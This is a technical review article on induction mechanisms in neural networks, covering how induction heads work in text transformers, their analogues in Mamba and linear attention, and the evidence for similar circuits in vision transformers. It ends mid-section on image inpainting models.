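# Induction-like mechanisms in vision transformers and attention-free architectures

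## What an induction mechanism is, and how to recognise one without text or attention

An induction mechanism is a learned procedure inside a neural network for continuing repeated patterns. If B came after A earlier in the input and A appears again, the mechanism locates the earlier A and raises the probability that the network predicts B. It works even when A and B never occurred together in training, so it doesn't depend on the network having memorised the pair.

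Researchers at Anthropic first described the mechanism in 2021, in very small text-trained versions of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. They traced it to two attention heads in different layers, a pair now known as the induction circuit. Transformers also process images and speech, and a second family of sequence models has no attention heads. Mamba is the best-known member of that family for language. Whether these other models contain the same mechanism depends a good deal on what "the same" means, because the original description includes attention heads, which some of them lack.

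### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments in a text model and small image patches in a vision transformer. The model turns each token into a vector, and each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running sum at a position is called its residual stream. Because layers add to this sum, one vector can hold the token's identity, its position, and the outputs of earlier layers at the same time.

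Attention heads move information between positions. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, use a simplified model with one head per layer. If $x_t$ is the residual stream at position $t$, the head computes

$$x'_t = W_O W_V \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, x_s, \qquad a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\big((W_K x_s)^\top (W_Q x_t)\big)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp\big((W_K x_r)^\top (W_Q x_t)\big)}$$

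and the layer adds $x'_t$ to $x_t$. The vector $W_Q x_t$ is the query and $W_K x_s$ is the key. Where a query and a key line up, the score is high, and the softmax (the fraction on the right) turns the scores into weights that sum to one. So $W_Q$ and $W_K$ settle where the head attends, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what it copies from there. These are separate matters, and a good deal of confusion about induction heads comes from measuring the first and assuming the second.

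The condition $s \le t$ is the causal mask, which prevents any position from receiving information from later ones. Language models that generate text have this mask, but many image encoders don't.

### One short sequence, position by position

Take the input A 2 C 3 F 9 C. It lists three pairs, each a letter and a digit, and then repeats one of the letters. The right continuation is 3. Researchers call this kind of test associative recall. Here C is the stored key, 3 is the stored value, and the final C is the query token. (The words clash with the key, value and query vectors inside attention, which are something else.)

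The first head of the circuit, the previous-token head, attends from every position to the one before it, based on position alone. At each position from the second on, it copies information about the preceding token into the residual stream.

| Position | Token | Mark written by the first head | Does the mark match the final C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | 2 | follows A | no |
| 3 | C | follows 2 | no |
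| 4 | 3 | follows C | yes |
| 5 | F | follows 3 | no |
| 6 | 9 | follows F | no |
| 7 | C | follows 9 | no |

The second head, which is the induction head itself, sits in a later layer. At position 7 it forms a query from the token C and compares it with the marks. Only position 4 matches, so the head attends there, copies the token 3, and raises its score as the next token. Position 3 holds the earlier C but doesn't match, because its mark is "follows 2". A head that matched tokens against tokens would attend to position 3 and copy C.

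For this to work, the model has to distinguish "this token is C" from "this token follows C", although both are stored in the same kind of vector. According to Bietti and colleagues, the first head's value and output matrices separate the two by remapping the embedding of C to a new direction, nearly at right angles to the original. The second head's key matrix then links this new direction back to the ordinary embedding of C.

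The match does not have to be perfect. If position 4 scores 5 and the six other positions score 0, the softmax gives position 4 a weight of $e^5/(e^5+6)$, about 0.96. With a thousand other positions at 0, the same score gives a weight of only about 0.13, so the gap in scores has to grow roughly as the logarithm of the input length to keep the weight high.

Trained networks can arrive at this arrangement. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer on such lists of items and labels and identified the circuit from its weights. The first layer attended to the previous position, the second attended to the token that the first had retrieved, and the output layer returned the second layer's result. For a simplified version of the model, they proved that training from zero weights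 changes the weights along only 19 dimensions, regardless of model size. Three of those dimensions corresponded to the three links of the circuit. When they froze the other sixteen, the circuit still emerged, slightly sooner than before.

The query token may have occurred more than once before, so the task definition has to specify which occurrence counts. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) define the correct output as the token right after the most recent earlier occurrence, or a blank symbol if there was none. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), which describes how to build transformers by hand for given tasks, notes that other versions of the task each have a slightly different solution.

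### Why one attention layer fails, and what a width-2 filter changes

A single head in the first layer cannot do all this, because an attention score depends only on the two positions it compares. At position 7 of the example, the head can compare C with the 3 at position 4, and that 3 carries no information about the C before it. The head could find position 3 by its content, or position 4 by counting three places back, but it cannot find position 4 based on the token before it.

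Experiments support this. Bietti and colleagues trained small transformers on Shakespeare-like character sequences. Within a sequence, each trigger character was always followed by the same character, but that following character changed from sequence to sequence. Two-layer models predicted the following characters with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same throughout training, and 95% when the triggers also varied. One-layer models reached about 55%.

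Sanford and colleagues proved that the limit lies in the architecture, which a failure in training could not show by itself. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who each hold part of an input made of pairs, much like the example above. Alice holds all the stored values, a string of $k$ bits. Bob holds the stored keys, exactly one of which matches the query token. Bob has to name the bit paired with that key, and only Alice may send a message. Since Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, she has to send at least $k$ bits.

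Suppose Alice and Bob have a one-layer transformer that solves the task. Each of Alice's tokens contributes to the attention sum according to its own content, regardless of its neighbours. Alice can therefore add up her contributions in advance and send Bob one short summary per head, and Bob can finish the calculation. If the transformer is small enough, the summaries total fewer than $k$ bits, which is impossible. The number of heads times the vector size times the bits of precision must therefore grow at least in proportion to the input length $n$. Two layers need only a constant number of heads, a constant vector size and precision that grows as $\log n$. The theorem still allows a one-layer model that is large enough to solve the task on short inputs, so a small toy model that does this doesn't contradict it.

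The proof also points to the way out. Alice can sum her contributions only because each token's key vector depends on that token alone. Let each key depend on the previous token as well, and she can no longer compute the sum without Bob's half of the input. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, made exactly this change and called it a "smeared key":

$$\hat{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

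Here $\alpha$ is one learned number per head, and $\sigma$ maps it to between 0 and 1. This is a convolution of width 2, a filter that slides along the sequence and blends each key with its left neighbour. At one extreme of $\alpha$, the key at position 4 of the example is the key of C. The filter then replaces the previous-token head, and a single attention head can perform the rest of the mechanism.

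In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) shifted values as well as keys and proved that one head in one layer can then compute an idealised induction function exactly. In toy experiments on random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, a one-layer model with the shift learned induction perfectly, and much faster than an ordinary two-layer model with twice the parameters. The shift made no difference when the task was to memorise fixed three-token sequences, where the answer has to come from the weights.

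A previous-token head is one way among others to mark a token with information about the token before it. A short convolution can also do this, and Mamba and its relatives include short convolutions as standard, four tokens wide by default in Mamba. This is why it is worth taking seriously the idea that they might run something like the induction circuit.

### How much of in-context learning do these heads explain?

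Induction heads became famous because Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that they might account for most in-context learning in large language models. In-context learning is the ability to do a task from examples in the input, with no change to the model's weights. They studied 34 transformers over the course of training. Heads with the induction pattern formed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at using context, as measured by the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. That difference rose from under 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) to about 0.4 and stayed there. One-layer models showed neither change.

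Two interventions showed more than a coincidence of timing. With smeared keys, even one-layer models improved at using context, and deeper models did so earlier than without them. Removing induction heads from small models without feed-forward layers eliminated almost all the gain from context. The researchers did not remove induction heads from their largest models, and they rated their evidence there as correlational.

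The correction came in 2025 and depended largely on what was measured. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head's output encodes which task the examples demonstrate, such as "give the antonym". To find these heads, they scrambled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

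Yin and Steinhardt then disabled heads of each kind and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. Disabling induction heads also seemed to reduce it, but the two kinds of head are correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head scores around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. They therefore repeated the test without disabling the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads then did about as much damage as disabling heads at random. On the old measure, the difference in error between early and late tokens, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models, though the margin narrowed with size. Both groups of researchers had measured real effects, but they had used the same name for different ones.

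Many function-vector heads began training as induction heads and changed later, which led Yin and Steinhardt to guess that induction is a stepping stone. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested something close to that guess in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, training a one-billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the data. Accuracy at repeating random tokens fell by 66% relative to an ordinary model. Yet on 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples, the model averaged 19.5% against the ordinary model's 20.6%. It did better than the ordinary model (22.1% against 15.1%) once the examples no longer contained the answer by chance. An abrupt, strong phase of induction therefore does not look necessary, but weaker induction may still be a stepping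 stone, because the training reduced copying without eliminating it and the main comparison rests on one random seed.

How far the newer picture holds also depends on how a model gets its depth. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found the same division of labour in three models of about 3 billion parameters. But the model deepened during training by duplicating layers and the model that runs a block of layers twice both relied more on induction heads for few-shot tasks than the conventional model did.

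A vision model's ability to learn a new category from a few examples is by itself weak evidence of an induction circuit, since language models do much of their learning from examples through other mechanisms.

### State-space models and linear attention

An attention head keeps the key and value vectors of every earlier token available, so its memory grows with the input. A state-space model carries forward a state of fixed size and updates it at each token. In its simplest form,

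$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the read-out. With $A$, $B$ and $C$ fixed, the whole computation amounts to one long convolution, which makes it fast, but the model then treats every token alike. Gu and Dao proposed a remedy in *Mamba* (2023): let the update depend on the current token, so that the model can write some tokens into the state and let others pass. The price is that a convolution can no longer stand in for the recurrence.

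Its successor Mamba-2 has a form that is easier to compare with attention. In the notation of *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), leaving out a final gate and projection,

$$H_t = a_t\,H_{t-1} + \tilde{x}_t\, b_t^\top, \qquad y_t = H_t\, c_t$$

The state $H_t$ is now a matrix. The number $a_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state survives. The vectors $\tilde{x}_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ come from the input by way of the short convolution, which for a width of four has the form

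$$\tilde{x}_t = w_0 x_t + w_1 x_{t-1} + w_2 x_{t-2} + w_3 x_{t-3}$$

followed by a simple nonlinearity.

Linear attention reaches nearly the same equations from the other side. Drop the softmax from an attention head, and the output at position $t$ becomes a plain sum in which the brackets can move:

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} v_s\,(k_s^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{s \le t} v_s k_s^\top\Big) q_t = S_t\, q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

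The sum in the large brackets doesn't depend on the query, so the model can build it up token by token and discard the tokens. If $a_t = 1$ in Mamba-2, and $\tilde{x}$ is treated as the value, $b$ as the key and $c$ as the query, the two recurrences are the same.

Now run the example through this recurrence. Write $e_A$, $e_2$ and so on for the tokens' vectors, and suppose for simplicity that they have length one and stand at right angles to each other. If key and value both come from the current token, the state adds up terms like $e_C e_C^\top$ and $e_3 e_3^\top$. Querying it with $e_C$ returns $e_C$, which is the one-layer failure over again. Suppose instead that a short convolution takes the key from the previous token. After the last position the state is

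$$S_7 = e_2 e_A^\top + e_C e_2^\top + e_3 e_C^\top + e_F e_3^\top + e_9 e_F^\top + e_C e_9^\top$$

and $S_7 e_C = e_3$. The six terms are the six marks in the table, held in one matrix instead of spread over six positions. The model writes the association between C and 3 into the state at position 4 and retrieves it by content at position 7.

That construction is theoretical, and interventions on Mamba's short convolution address whether training produces it. It also relies on orthogonal vectors. A $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ of them, and storing more pairs than that causes interference. An ordinary attention head doesn't have this limit because it doesn't store the pairs in a shared matrix.

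### Three tests of "the same mechanism"

A Mamba layer has no softmax weights to plot. Unrolling the recurrence shows how much each earlier input contributes to the current output, but the resulting coefficients can be negative, need not sum to one, and apply to inputs that the short convolution has already mixed with their neighbours. The standard way of spotting an induction head is therefore unavailable. Rather than asking whether a model has induction heads, it is more useful to split the claim that its mechanism is the same as an induction head into three tests, since the same model can pass some and fail others.

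- Same behaviour. The model continues repeats of novel material. The novelty matters, because a model that predicts "Potter" after "Harry" may be using an association stored in its weights during training (in-weight learning). Random pairings, drawn afresh for every input, rule that out.
- Same flow of information. The model stores the association between A and B at an intermediate position, normally that of B, and later finds it by content, using the repeated A.
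- Same components. A previous-token head does the storing, and an induction head in a later layer does the matching and copying.

The smeared-key transformer passes the first two tests and half of the third, because it has an induction head but needs no previous-token head. The linear-attention construction passes the first two and fails the third. A less obvious case is a transformer that finds the earlier C itself, works out that C's position was 3, and then attends to position 4 because 4 comes after 3. It too would use two attention heads, but it fails the second test because its result doesn't depend on a "follows C" mark. Its outputs wouldn't reveal this failure, since its answers would be the same as the circuit's.

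The middle test is the most useful one outside text transformers, because other mechanisms can easily produce the same behaviour and the components are too specific to one architecture. In image models, even the first step has to be adapted, because "the token before" depends on reading order and an image patch has neighbours on all sides. The nearest counterpart of a previous-token head is an offset head, which attends to the adjacent patch in a fixed direction.

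### What the methods can and cannot show

Attention-pattern scores are the cheapest evidence. Yin and Steinhardt feed a model 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again, $r_1 \dots r_{50}\, r'_1 \dots r'_{50}$, and add up how strongly a head attends from each repeated token to the token after its first occurrence:

$$S = \sum_{i} a_{\,r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

The average of this quantity over many random sequences, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is called the induction score or prefix-matching score. It measures where a head attends, but not what the head copies or whether later layers use it. The 2022 definition by Olsson and colleagues requires both that the head attend to the right token and that its output raise that token's score. Later work often checks only the first condition.

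A head can score high on prefix matching but low on copying. Among the heads that Olsson and colleagues displayed from a 13-billion-parameter model, one had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 and a copying score of 0.20. It helped with translation by attending to the matching word in another language. Some heads with high prefix-matching scores even lower the probability of the correct token. In the model that Şahin and colleagues trained without pressure to copy, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores did this, as did two of the top ten in their ordinary model.

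Some of the prefix-matching score may not reflect learning to copy. Şahin and colleagues took a randomly initialised model and inserted the output of an early layer containing previous-token heads from a partly trained copy. The highest prefix-matching score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. That is still low, but several of the heads that responded were already biased towards prefix matching at initialisation and were among the top scorers at the end of training.

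Ablation, or knockout, removes a component and measures what the model can no longer do. Researchers either set the component's output to zero or replace it with its average over many inputs. The average is usually better, since later layers may never receive a zero in normal operation. Ablation shows that the behaviour depends on a component, which no attention score can do, but it reveals little about what the component contributes. A model that loses its previous-token head might fail at recall because it can't store pairs, or because it has lost something more general about word order. Correlated components can also mislead, as the first round of removals by Yin and Steinhardt shows. The measurement itself can be misleading too. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most of the other heads appeared to increase in-context learning. They attributed this to damage to ordinary prediction,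 which left more for the context to contribute.

Interchange intervention, also called activation patching, is the method best suited to the second test. It replaces one internal activation with the value it takes on another input and leaves everything else alone. For example, the original input A 2 C 3 F 9 C can be paired with A 2 F 3 C 9 C, which has two letters exchanged and the answer 9. The model runs on the original input, but the first head's output at positions 4 and 6 is replaced with its output from the second input. The visible tokens have not changed, and C still stands directly before 3, but the mark at position 4 is now "follows F" and the mark at position 6 is "follows C". If the model uses the marks, its answer should switch from 3 to 9. If it finds the earlier C and steps one place to the right, the answer should remain 3.

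The same experiment works on a model with no attention if we can name the activation that would carry the mark. In Mamba, the natural candidate is the output of the short convolution. A positive result is strong evidence that the chosen activation carries the association. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the model may also hold the same information elsewhere, or spread it over several tokens so that no single substitution changes the answer.

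## Image encoders such as ViT and Vision Mamba

An image encoder turns a picture into vectors that other software can use to name what is in the picture, search for it or outline its objects. The vision transformer (ViT) uses the same kind of attention layer as a text transformer, but its tokens are image patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide. Vision Mamba uses state-space layers instead of attention.

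### What changes when the tokens are patches

Image patches rarely repeat exactly, the way tokens do in text, because light and viewpoint vary and the patch grid cuts the same object in different places. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a feature in the first layer of a ViT that responds to an L-shaped corner when it lines up with the patch grid, but not when it straddles several patches. An induction-like mechanism for images would therefore have to match patches approximately, and the experimenter has to decide what counts as a repeat.

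ViTs have no causal mask, which allows a second induction-like mechanism. In a causal text model, the first A cannot attend to the B that comes after it, so the link between them has to be stored at B ("follows A"). In a ViT, the patch that shows A can attend to its right-hand neighbour and store "B is on the right". A later head could then match another patch that shows A to this one and copy the stored information. The association is still stored at an intermediate position and found by content, but that position is A's instead of B's. Any test of information flow in an image encoder has to check both positions.

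A classifier also has no next token to predict. It is trained to give one answer for the whole image, not to output the content of a particular patch, so there is no obvious output in which to detect successful copying. Classification may not need much communication between patches either. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, trained a small ViT on photographs from 100 categories. The ordinary model reached 78.2% accuracy. With every attention layer removed, so that each patch was processed alone before the results were averaged, it still reached 69.2%. The model's 36 attention heads, including any marking and matching they do, therefore add about nine points on this task. Encoders that learn by filling in hidden patches are an exception, because copying from a repeat would help them directly.

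Researchers can still look in a classifier for heads that mark a patch with information about its neighbour, heads that find a patch by its content, and a connection between the two kinds of head. They have to add a read-out to see the copying.

### Offset heads

Offset heads are a good candidate for the marking step. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2023) compared six ViTs with the same architecture (12 layers of 12 heads, and a 14 by 14 grid of patches) but different training, and found heads with vertical or horizontal offsets in all six.

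| Model | What it learns from | Layer of the offset head shown |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supervised | category labels | 3 |
| CLIP | captions paired with images | 4 |
| DINO | altered views of the same image | 4 |
| MoCo-v3 | altered views of the same image | 3 |
| MAE | filling in missing parts of images | 5 |
| BEiT | filling in missing parts of images | 2 |

To find these heads, they took the attention map of every patch in 5,000 photographs, centred each map on the attending patch, and averaged the maps for each head. A head that always attends one patch to the left then produces a bright spot left of centre. They also found heads that attend to their own patch, to a symmetrical neighbourhood, or along a row or column. This method is good at detecting heads that attend by position, but it would miss an induction head, because the matching patch is in a different place in each image and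 the average would be a blur.

Walmer and colleagues suggest that offset heads are "fundamentally necessary" for ViTs because the architecture has no built-in operation for checking whether one feature lies to the left of another. A convolutional network can do this directly, but a ViT head with a symmetrical neighbourhood can't distinguish left from right. Very different kinds of training produced offset heads in six models, but knockout experiments would be needed to test whether a model depends on them.

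The averaged attention maps show that offset heads, like previous-token heads, attend by position, though in more directions than text allows. The maps can't show whether offset heads also copy the content they attend to. An offset head may well write a neighbouring patch's content into the residual stream in a form that a later head can match, but it may also serve a simpler purpose. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traces a curve-detecting circuit in which colour contrasts in the first layer feed line detectors in the second, which feed curve detectors in the third and fourth. Detecting a line that runs across two patches requires information from the neighbouring patch. Offset heads could supply that information without any later matching step, which would be enough reason for training to produce them.

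Offset heads do at least appear early, as the marking step requires, and the positional information they depend on is available there. The same feature study found early features that respond to single rows, columns or patches and together cover the whole grid. Later layers look less promising for a matching head in the fully supervised and CLIP models, where attention in layers 7 to 12 settles into sparse patterns that repeat across heads and have no apparent relation to the layout of the image. If those two models contain heads that match patches by content, those heads are most likely in the middle layers.

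### Comparing two objects

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond the Doors of Perception* that ViTs also compare objects in their middle layers. They fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether two simple objects in an image were the same. Each object had one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and two objects counted as the same only if both shape and colour matched. They aligned the objects with the patch grid, which removes much of the difficulty with continuous images. In a harder task, the models saw two pairs of objects and judged whether both pairs had the same relation. Models pretrained with CLIP or DINOv2 (DINO's successor) reached at least 97% accuracy on held-out images in both tasks.

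In the CLIP model, object patches at first attended mainly to other patches of the same object, and this attention peaked at layer 3. Attention to the other object in the pair peaked at layer 6, or layer 5 in the harder task. After layer 6, nearly all attention from object patches went to the background, which may mean that the model had moved its computation to the background patches.

Interventions support this two-stage reading. Lepori and colleagues searched the residual stream for separate subspaces that hold an object's colour and its shape. They then replaced one object's colour with a colour from another image, leaving its shape unchanged. When the replacement made the two objects match, the model's answer switched from "different" to "same". These swaps worked in the early layers, but their success rate fell to chance or below from layer 5 on, as expected if the comparison had already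 taken place. The comparison also worked for some colours and shapes that no real object had. It worked well with sums of two real representations, less well with blends, and not at all with random vectors.

In the harder task, they identified one direction in the residual stream for "same" and one for "different". Adding the "different" direction to a matching pair reversed the model's answer. This worked reliably at layer 5 but not in deeper layers. As a control, they added the direction that already applied to the pair, which had little effect.

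This is strong causal evidence that a ViT can compare two objects, but much weaker evidence for the matching step of induction, in which a head has to select one position among many because its content matches. The two-object images contain only one other object to attend to, and the attention scores average over "same" and "different" images, so a head that attends to the other object whether or not it matches would produce the same peak at layer 6. Another difference from induction is that the model computes whether the objects are the same, whereas an induction head retrieves what came next to the match. Lepori and colleagues did not identify the individual heads and feed-forward blocks that carry out the comparison, leaving that to future work.

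Not every ViT learns to work in stages. The original DINO model showed no clear sequence from within-object to between-object attention in the harder task. When Lepori and colleagues trained a ViT from scratch on a limited set of shape and colour combinations, it reached only 76.5% accuracy on test images in the two-object task. Adding a training term that encouraged attention first within objects and then between them raised this to 93.9%. In the harder task, the from-scratch model stayed at chance (50.1%). Adding either that term or one that separated shape from colour did little for test accuracy, but adding both raised it to 94.1%. Two layers of attention make a two-step circuit possible, but these models needed either extensive pretraining or extra training terms to learn one.

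### Object binding is not prefix matching

Work on object binding measures a different relation between patches: whether they belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a frozen model's activations, to answer this from two patch vectors $x$ and $y$:

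$$\text{score}(x,y) = \sigma\big(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b\big)$$

The product of two projected vectors has the same form as the query-key comparison in an attention head, so a head could in principle compute this relation directly. On the large DINOv2 model, the probe was right for 90.2% of pairs, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". The best accuracy was 84.2% for a ViT trained on category labels, 82.9% for CLIP and 76.3% for MAE.

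The evidence that attention heads use this information is weak. In two middle layers, attention weights correlated with the probe's scores at 0.16 and 0.20, which accounts for 3 to 4% of the variance, and part of the correlation could arise simply because both quantities tend to be higher for nearby patches. An intervention gives better evidence that the information affects the model's performance. At layer 18, Li and colleagues took the part of each patch vector that the probe relies on and shuffled it among the patches of an image. The model's score for outlining individual objects, measured as overlap with the true outlines, fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and DINO's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. The shuffle doesn't show which heads were affected, and Li and colleagues do not claim a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks.

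Much of the signal also turns out to depend on distance. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how often a probe of this kind links two patches of the same object when they lie $d$ patches apart, and fitted

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

For DINOv3 on COCO photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart, with a length scale $\lambda$ of about 5.5 patches. In a separate measurement, accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 patches or more. Induction needs a match that holds at any distance, but most of this signal weakens as distance grows. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, though the decline appeared with three kinds of probe and two image collections.

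A more basic mismatch is that the repeated A in an induction task is a *second* object that looks like the first, and a perfect binding signal would keep the two apart. Li and colleagues illustrated the difference with an image of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2, the probe grouped patches by surface appearance. In the middle layers it increasingly separated one car from another, but towards the top of the network it began to group all the red cars together.

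That late grouping by class is closer to what a matching head could use. Singal also measured it. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes, and the gap remained when he compared only pairs at similar distances. A classifier based on the similarity of the patch vectors showed a gap of only 5 to 6 points. So ViTs represent two objects as members of the same class, beyond simple resemblance. These results don't show whether any attention head uses this information to find the other object and then copies what lies beside it.

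### Are the two steps connected?

In text transformers, the connection is called key composition because the previous-token head acts through the induction head's key. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines an example in the language model GPT-2, where head 11 of layer 4 feeds head 5 of layer 5. A ViT version would need an offset head whose output changes where a specific later head attends, which none of the studies above demonstrates. Walmer and colleagues examined heads one at a time, Lepori and colleagues manipulated the representations of objects, and the binding studies analysed pairs of patches.

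Circuit discovery seems like a natural tool here because it searches for connections between components. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) applied it to ViTs at the level of individual edges, each running from one component's output to a later component's input. For each category, they paired photographs of the object with copies in which software had removed the object and filled the gap with background. They tested the edges one by one, substituting the activation from the object-free image and discarding the edge if the model's preference for the correct category barely changed.

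In a standard ViT, fewer than 10% of the edges survived, and they preserved almost perfect accuracy on images of the category. Żukowska and colleagues also used circuits to defend CLIP against misleading words printed on photographs, which often make it name the word instead of the object. They found the edges responsible and suppressed the activity that the word had caused along them. For large printed words, this cut the attack's success rate from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean photographs fell by about one point. Repeated searches for the same category returned somewhat different circuits, with an overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) of 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers attribute this to redundancy in the model.

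The method can't show whether two heads are linked by key composition, which induction would depend on. To keep the search manageable, Żukowska and colleagues merge the inputs of all attention heads in a layer into one shared node. An edge can therefore run from an offset head to "attention in layer 6", but it can't specify which head in layer 6 uses the information, or whether the information enters through the query, the key or the value. Splitting the shared node for a handful of candidate heads would be feasible, even if doing so for the whole network is not.

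Other recent methods leave out a different kind of evidence, namely which patch sent information to which. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* follows interpretable features from layer to layer, and one of its circuits combines green colour and round shape into the category "Granny Smith". Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, trace how CLIP and DINO use concrete cues such as fire to recognise an idea such as "angry" in an icon. Both methods average each feature's activity over all the patches of the image, which makes the circuits small enough to read but removes the evidence of transfer between patches. A circuit that serves only to move information from one patch to another would therefore leave little trace in the results.

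### An induction test for images

The experiment that would answer the question isn't especially difficult. It can borrow the repeated random sequence that Yin and Steinhardt use for text. Fill an image with random tiles, each exactly one patch in size, and paste the same block of tiles in two places. Let $p_i$ and $p'_i$ be the positions of tile $i$ in the two copies, and let $\delta$ be a step of one patch in some direction. An induction score for images is then

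$$S_\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{\,p'_i \to\, p_i + \delta}$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ tiles that have a neighbour in that direction within the block. A head scores high if each tile attends to the neighbour of its twin. The distance between the two blocks must vary at random from image to image, or a head with a fixed long-range offset would also score high. A high score at $\delta = 0$, where each tile attends to the twin itself, would be a reason to look for the other route, with the association stored at A.

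One test of the copying step turns the earlier example A 2 C 3 F 9 C into image tiles. The pairs A 2, C 3 and F 9 are scattered over the image, each digit to the right of its letter, along with a second C that has a blank tile to its right. Every image uses new pairings. If a frozen encoder performs something like induction, a linear probe trained on the blank tile's vector should predict 3 for this example. Chance is one in three, not one in ten, because a probe could do that well by guessing among the three digits in the image. The same test with vertical pairs would show whether the mechanism works in more than one direction.

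If the probe succeeds, interchange interventions can locate the association. A second image swaps the letters C and F in their pairs, so that 3 stands beside F and 9 beside C. The encoder then runs on the original image, but with the offset heads' output at the tiles 3 and 9 replaced by their output from the second image. If the answer changes from 3 to 9, the marks on the digits carry the association, as in the text circuit. A test of the alternative route swaps the digits instead of the letters and replaces the output at the first C and at F. Knocking out the offset heads would be less informative, because a model that can no longer detect lines across patch borders may fail to recognise the tiles at all.

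The encoder should be frozen because fine-tuning could create the circuit that the test is meant to find. If a frozen encoder fails and a fine-tuned one succeeds, the architecture can learn induction, but ordinary image training did not produce it. Lepori and colleagues used models fine-tuned to compare objects, so fine-tuning could also explain their results.

### Vision Mamba and other attention-free encoders

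All of these studies used encoders with attention. For Vision Mamba, the architecture itself gives some idea of what to expect. The model reads the patches row by row as one long sequence, once forwards and once backwards, and combines the results. Unrolling the simplified recurrence for Mamba-2 gives, for the forward pass,

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, \tilde{x}_s, \qquad \alpha_{t,s} = (a_{s+1} \cdots a_t)\, b_s^\top c_t$$

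and the backward pass fills in the coefficients for later patches. Arranged in a grid, the values $\alpha_{t,s}$ look like an attention map. Vision Mamba builds on the original Mamba, in which each channel has its own rates of decay, so one layer yields hundreds of such maps and not one per head.

According to the formula, a spot on the map can be bright for two reasons. The factor $b_s^\top c_t$ compares content, much as attention compares a key with a query. The product of the $a$ terms only measures how much of the state remains since patch $s$. In a grid 14 patches wide, the neighbour on the left is one step back and the neighbour above is 14 steps back. If every $a$ were 0.9, the left neighbour would keep 90% of its weight and the upper neighbour about 23%. A map that fades with distance may therefore reflect the reading order more than anything the model has learned about the image.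 Detecting content matching would require dividing out the decay or examining $b_s^\top c_t$ directly.

The short convolution is the natural counterpart of an offset head, but in a model that reads row by row, it links patches only horizontally and can't reach the patch above. It spans four tokens, so it can add information about the patches just before a given patch in the row, and the backward scan can do the same for the patches just after it. At the start of a row, the preceding token is the last patch of the row above. If Vision Mamba uses the convolution for induction, it should recall left-right pairs in the tile test more easily than vertical pairs. Related models that also scan by columns should show a smaller difference. In both kinds of model, the activation to exchange is the convolution's output at the digit tile.

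Accuracy on photographs can't replace such a test. Murphy's ViT came within nine points of its full accuracy with no communication between patches, so an attention-free encoder could classify images well and still be unable to recall any pairs.

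## Image-generating and image-completing transformers

Copying one patch's content to another place helps a model that has to produce part of an image, though it does little for a classifier, because any repeat in the visible part is a clue to the missing part. Some image-producing models fill a hole in one step, using everything around it. Others generate an image token by token, as a language model writes text.

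### Filling in the last cell of a grid

A model that fills holes can also pick up a task from an example. Bar, Gandelsman and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompting via Image Inpainting*, put an example and a new case into a single image and left the last cell blank:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | photograph of a cat | mask of that cat: white on black |
| Bottom | photograph of another cat (the query) | blank, for the model to fill |

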